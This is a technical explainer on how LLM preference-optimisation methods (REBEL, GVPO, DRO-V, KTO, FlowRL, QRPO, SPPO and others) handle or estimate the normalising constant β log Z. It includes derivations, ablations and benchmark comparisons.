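The residual of a response, u(y) = r(x,y) − β·ℓ(y), is the part of its reward that the implicit reward does not account for. Under the optimal policy, every response to a prompt has the same residual, β log Z(x). A pointwise loss with the constant c is the average of (u(y) − c)². For a given policy, the c that minimises this loss is the average residual, and the minimum loss is the variance of the residuals.

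Now draw two responses, y and y′, independently from the same distribution. Because they are independent, the average of u(y)·u(y′) is (E[u])², so

E[(u(y) − u(y′))²] = 2·E[u²] − 2·(E[u])² = 2·Var(u).

The left-hand side is REBEL's pairwise loss, so this loss is twice the pointwise squared loss with the best constant for each prompt. In the three-response example, the residuals at the start of training are the rewards, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their variance under the reference policy is 0.1525, and the average squared difference between the residuals of two random responses is twice that, 0.305.

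Richemond and colleagues derive the same link in an appendix. Their formula for two responses has a factor of ½ where the identity gives ¼, and they sample the responses from the policy being trained instead of from the data, but neither slip affects the argument.

The best constant changes as the policy changes. In the example, with responses from the reference policy, it rises from 0.35 (the mean reward) at the start of training to 0.514 (the true β log Z) at the optimum.

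### Larger groups

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, extend the idea to k responses per prompt. They observe that most training methods add up the gradients of log π(y|x) over a group of responses, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights sum to zero, any number that is the same for the whole group drops out, including β log Z. GVPO (group variance policy optimisation) gets such weights by subtracting the group's average residual ū from each residual. Its loss is proportional to

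Σ (u_i − ū)²,

which equals the sum of squared differences over all pairs in the group, divided by k. With k = 2, this is half of REBEL's loss. AGRO, which Tang, Cohen and colleagues tested on competition problems, fits the constant in the same way.

Fitting the constant requires at least two responses per prompt, but using only two wastes much of the data. The fit uses one degree of freedom per prompt, so a pair leaves one out of two and a group of five leaves four out of five. If the residuals are roughly normal, measuring their variance to a given accuracy takes twice as many responses in separate pairs as it would with a known mean, but only 25 per cent more in groups of five. However, for a fixed total number of responses, larger groups mean fewer prompts.

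Pairs are especially wasteful when responses are graded only as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of random pairs have equal rewards and give no gradient at the start of a round. In groups of 16 responses, the rewards are all equal only about 19 per cent of the time. Even when the rewards differ, a pair shows which response is better but not whether either is good. Matrenok and colleagues point out that training on a pair of excellent responses still lowers the probability of one of them. With a known constant, training would raise the probability of both.

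Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only one that minimises GVPO's loss, as long as the sampling distribution can produce every response that the reference policy can. They present this as an advantage over DPO, but the result depends on averaging over all possible responses. On a finite group, GVPO, like any pairwise loss, does not determine the overall level of the log-ratios. The 2025 paper also claims that uniqueness rules out poor local minima and guarantees convergence. Neither conclusion follows for a neural network, and the corresponding passage in the extended version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), claims only that the target is well defined.

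The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five responses per problem and β = 0.1. GVPO averaged 52.0 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for GRPO and 49.3 for GSPO, which did best of the eight other methods in the 2026 comparison. The lead over GRPO was much smaller when the experiment was repeated with ten random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the averages work out at 42.9 and 41.7. The large gap on the 7B model may therefore be partly due to chance.

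An ablation in the same paper removed parts of the variance of the log-ratio, which with β = 1 is Var(log π) − 2·Cov(log π, log π_ref) plus a term that training cannot change. Removing either the variance term or the covariance term alone made the model produce gibberish and score zero on every benchmark. This result is less dramatic than it looks, because the two terms are parts of one penalty. Without the variance term, the loss rewards ever larger log-probabilities for text that the reference policy already favours. Without the covariance term, the penalty pulls all sampled responses towards the same log-probability, regardless of their length. Removing both terms did less damage, with scores from 7 to 73 per cent, although training still diverged after about a tenth of the steps.

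### A case where the constant is zero

The 2026 paper also applies GVPO to distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher π_t. Here the reward is log π_t(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) and β is 1, so the reference policy cancels and the loss becomes the variance of log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) within a group.

In this case nobody needs to fit the constant. Putting the reward into the definition of Z gives Σ π_ref·(π_t/π_ref) = Σ π_t = 1, so log Z is exactly zero. A pointwise loss could push log π − log π_t towards zero for each response separately. Subtracting the group average may still reduce noise.

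When the constant is known to be zero, length normalisation also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a preference loss, dividing log-ratios by length leaves behind a multiple of log Z, which usually changes the optimal policy. In distillation, Zhang and colleagues divide log π − log π_t by a power of the response's length to stop the student's answers from getting shorter. They prove that the teacher remains the only optimum. The weighted differences within a prompt must all equal the same constant, which can only be zero because both models' probabilities sum to one.

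### Learning the constant with a second network

Groups are no help when each prompt has one response. DRO-V, the practical version of DRO from Richemond and colleagues, trains a separate value network V(x) alongside the policy. Both networks minimise the average of

½·(r(x,y) − V(x) − β·ℓ(y))².

The optimal policy together with V = β log Z gives zero loss. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other combination does, provided that the data and the reference policy cover the same responses. As in REBEL's exact fit, the probabilities must sum to one, so V(x) can only be β log Z(x). The two networks can therefore learn without an explicit constraint linking them.

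If V were always at its best value, DRO-V's loss would again be the variance of the residuals. But V can pool information across similar prompts, whereas GVPO pools it across responses to one prompt. Without this pooling, if each prompt occurs only once, the value network can memorise them all and set V(x) to the reward of the only response, which makes the loss zero before the policy has learned anything. The theorem excludes this case by assuming full coverage, but a real dataset does not exclude it. In the experiments, several responses could share a prompt, which makes memorisation less of a danger.

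Richemond and colleagues also tried a version without a value network, DRO-P, which minimises the variance of the residuals over a batch of different prompts. That variance includes the differences between the prompts' constants, so minimising it pushes the constants closer together even when they should differ. DRO-P improved on the starting model but performed worse than DRO-V.

The value network should learn at least as fast as the policy. With the policy's learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁴, raising the value network's from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased the win rate against the starting model from 76.8 to 79.1 per cent. The choice of β mattered more, with win rates of 70.5 per cent at β = 0.1, 78.9 at 1 and 76.6 at 5. The earlier ablations showed that V works better in its own network than in the policy's.

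### KTO's shared reference point

The main comparison was with KTO, which also learns from single responses. KTO gives a desirable response the value σ(β·(ℓ(y) − z₀)) and an undesirable one σ(β·(z₀ − ℓ(y))), each multiplied by a weight, and training maximises the average value. *MR-Align* (2025) writes the reference point z₀ as the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, averaged over the prompts in the dataset. According to *SLIME* (2026), implementations estimate z₀ from mismatched prompts and responses in a batch.

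Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same normalising constant for every prompt in a batch, which biases the policy. This is right about the sharing, but z₀ plays a different part from log Z. If people approve of a response with probability p and both weights are 1, its average value is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)·σ(β·(ℓ(y) − z₀)).

Whenever p is above ½, a higher log-ratio is always better, so the response has no finite target for z₀ to shift. Instead, z₀ determines where the gradient is strongest, which is at ℓ(y) = z₀. Sharing z₀ between prompts therefore mainly puts the strongest gradient at the wrong log-ratio.

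*KTO* (2024) defends the method on different grounds. Adding an amount h(x) to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, but it changes the human utility if z₀ stays fixed. Two reward functions can therefore explain people's choices equally well but imply different human utility. The paper also proves that when judgements conflict and the two weights are equal, a KTO update favours the response the majority prefers.

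Other papers cite conflicting results on how well this works. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) cites experiments in which KTO beat DPO and handled noisy data well. Matrenok and colleagues cite the SimPO experiments, in which KTO did worse than both DPO and SimPO.

Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models on UltraFeedback and asked PaLM 2 to compare the answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

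| Model | DRO-V against start | KTO against start | DRO-V against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 770 million parameters | 78.9 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| T5-XL, 3 billion parameters | 81.5 | 78.2 | 57.5 |

DRO-V clearly beat KTO, but the learned constant may not be the reason. DRO-V received numerical rewards, while KTO received only a label for whether each reward was above the batch average. That label discards the size of the reward, and it can mark a good answer to a hard prompt as undesirable if answers to other prompts in the batch have higher rewards. KTO's β was the best of three values tried. DRO-V used a default β, which was also the best of the three tried for DRO-V. The gap between the methods was smaller on the larger model.

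### Trajectory balance

A similar loss came from a different field. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models that learn to produce objects in proportion to their reward. One of their standard losses, trajectory balance, becomes

(log Z_φ(x) + ℓ(y) − r(x,y)/β)²

for a language model, where Z_φ is a learned estimate of Z. Apart from a constant factor, this is DRO-V's loss. *FlowRL* (2025) uses it to train reasoning models, with the aim of keeping several kinds of good solution instead of only the most rewarding kind. Its Z_φ is a small three-layer network that reads the language model's final hidden state for the prompt. An earlier method, FOR, learned a single number for all prompts.

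Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, argue that the learned constant does more harm than good. The language model starts with billions of trained parameters, whereas Z_φ starts from random weights and has only a few hundred steps to learn. When they replaced log Z_φ with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, average accuracy rose from 35.61 to 36.19 per cent. In a public log of a FlowRL run, the gradient norm had a median of about 1,100, compared with 0.2 for GRPO, and exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

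The random-number result is weaker evidence against learned constants than it appears, and it is compatible with the DRO-V result. FlowRL trains on responses from a recent copy of the model. When a model trains on its own samples, any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged, so random numbers should do about as well as a perfect log Z, apart from added noise. DRO-V trains on a fixed dataset, where the constant does affect the gradient, and there separate values beat a shared one.

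GFlowRL replaces Z_φ with the average residual of the current group, computed before the update and then held fixed. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it reached a rating of 2,048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL. But GFlowRL also clips large errors and weights responses to correct for outdated samples, so the gain may not come from the constant alone. Liu and colleagues also tried minimising the variance directly, which is close to what GVPO does, but the resulting model was barely better than the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues had much better results with a variance loss, so the performance of these methods seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

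### Estimating it before training

Another option is to estimate β log Z once from reference samples and reuse the estimate. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this in its A*-PO method, then fits single responses from the current policy. The estimate is too low on average because it takes the logarithm of an average of exp(r/β) over a few samples. This bias should matter little at the start of each batch, since the model being trained generated the responses.

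OAPL, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), makes the same kind of estimate from each group of sampled responses and trains on slightly outdated samples. Like β log Z itself, the estimate moves from the highest reward in the group towards the mean as β grows.

### Making the constant known

QRPO removes the need to estimate Z by changing the reward. Matrenok and colleagues replace r(x,y) with its quantile q, the share of reference responses to the same prompt whose reward is no higher. A reference response has a 30 per cent chance of falling in the bottom 30 per cent of reference responses, and likewise for any other percentage. So if ties are negligible, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the original rewards looked like. Averaging exp(q/β) over a uniform distribution gives

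Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β·(e^(1/β) − 1),

which is the same for every prompt. For small β, β log Z is very nearly 1 + β log β.

| β | β log Z | Reference responses that should gain probability | Target for the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | +2.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | +4.6 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | +6.9 nats |

The best response should become about 1/β times as likely. The resulting policy is close to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the best. At β = 0.1, N is 11.

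Other transformations of the quantile also have known constants. Using log q as the reward gives Z = β/(1 + β) and reproduces best-of-N exactly, but it did slightly worse in preliminary experiments.

### What QRPO costs

The exact formula is for a different reward, and therefore a different optimal policy. Quantiles preserve the order of responses but not the distances between them. A prompt whose answers are almost equally good gets the same spread of rewards as one where the best answer is much better than the rest. Every answer better than all the reference responses gets a quantile of 1, so the reward becomes less informative as the model improves. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy from time to time.

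The formula also fails when rewards tie. Suppose rewards are right or wrong, the reference policy is right 25 per cent of the time, and β = 0.1. A wrong answer has a quantile of 0.75 and a right one has a quantile of 1. The true β log Z is then 0.883, not the 0.770 given by the standard formula, and it depends on the success rate. The standard formula would give right answers a target of +2.3 nats, which would raise their total probability from 0.25 to an impossible 2.5. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, where Z must be calculated from the estimated success rate.

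The quantile is estimated from n reference responses per prompt, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.29 with three responses. Dividing by β gives an error of at most 2.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 96 nats at β = 0.003. These errors are large, but they are bounded and average out to zero over many prompts. By contrast, an estimate of log Z for normally distributed rewards can be far too low even with billions of samples.

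With a single reference response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response's reward is at least as high as the reference response's, and 0 otherwise. QRPO then learns from a win-or-lose comparison, much as IPO does, but still gives each response its own target.

Matrenok and colleagues tested how many reference responses, n, QRPO needs. When the training responses came from the reference policy, performance rose steadily with n. When they came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses were nearly enough, because most training responses scored higher than almost everything the reference policy wrote. At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's responses was better even for fairly small n. At β = 0.003, training on the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall.

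### How well QRPO works

For the chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, varying the data, the learning rate and β, and chose the best on a validation set. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | REBEL | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
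| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was first or joint first in every row, but it led SimPO by at most 3 points. It used three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air, so its strong results on Magpie-Air came from effectively one comparison per training response.

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, QRPO reached 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO, 26.1 for REBEL, 22.3 for SimPO and 20.9 for the starting model. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, so QRPO's lead over DPO is plausible but uncertain. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to the information lost when pass rates are converted to preferences. But REBEL keeps the size of the reward differences and still did worse than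 DPO, so lost information can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO and REBEL. Their reward model had been trained to resist length bias, and turning its scores into preferences seems to bring the bias back. REBEL is a pairwise method and shows the same benefit, so the benefit probably comes from using numerical rewards and not from the exact constant. QRPO's answers may still be long in some settings. On Llama with UltraFeedback, its win rate fell from 65.6 to 49.8 per cent when corrected for length.

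The clearest evidence for fixed targets comes from the log-ratios during training. On one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, those averages imply targets of +1.4 and −3.2 nats. After an initial dip, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. At β = 0.01, the same preferred responses would have an average target of −4.4 nats, so lowering their probability would be correct under QRPO.

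No experiment compares QRPO with DRO-V. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO-V out because it trains two networks and has no public implementation.

### SPPO's constant, reconsidered

If the preference model ranks responses strictly, a response's win rate against the current policy is its quantile, so the quantile formula gives the exact constant for SPPO. At SPPO's setting of β = 0.001 (η = 1000), β log Z is then 0.993, whereas SPPO uses 0.5.

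A response that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons has a target of +400 nats under SPPO and −93 nats under the exact formula. Under the exact formula, only responses with a win rate above 99.3 per cent should gain probability. A random group of five contains such a response about 3.4 per cent of the time, so for the other 96.6 per cent of prompts the exact target lowers the probability of all five.

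Using the exact constant would probably have made SPPO worse. SPPO trains on only the best and worst of five sampled responses, so most updates would lower the probability of both. The lost probability would go to the three middle-ranked responses or to text outside the sample. The optimal policy also lowers the probability of nearly every response, but only because it moves that probability to rare, excellent responses, which a sample of five seldom contains.

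The constant of ½ also makes each round far less extreme than the exact constant would. Since ½ is the average win rate, SPPO is using the mean-reward approximation, and the condition for its minimum gives the policy that a perfect fit would reach. With every response included, samples from the current policy and a small β, responses with a win rate P below ½ lose almost all their probability. The probability of the others is multiplied by about 8·(P − ½), so even the best response becomes only four times as likely. The new policy would beat the old one 83 per cent of the time. With the exact constant, the best response would become about 1,000 times as likely, and the new policy would win 99.9 per cent of the time.

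The factor 8·(P − ½) does not contain η, so once η is large, changing it barely alters SPPO's target policy. With the exact constant, a larger η always makes the target more extreme. SPPO's constant is therefore a poor estimate of log Z, but it is a workable limit on how much the policy can change in each round.
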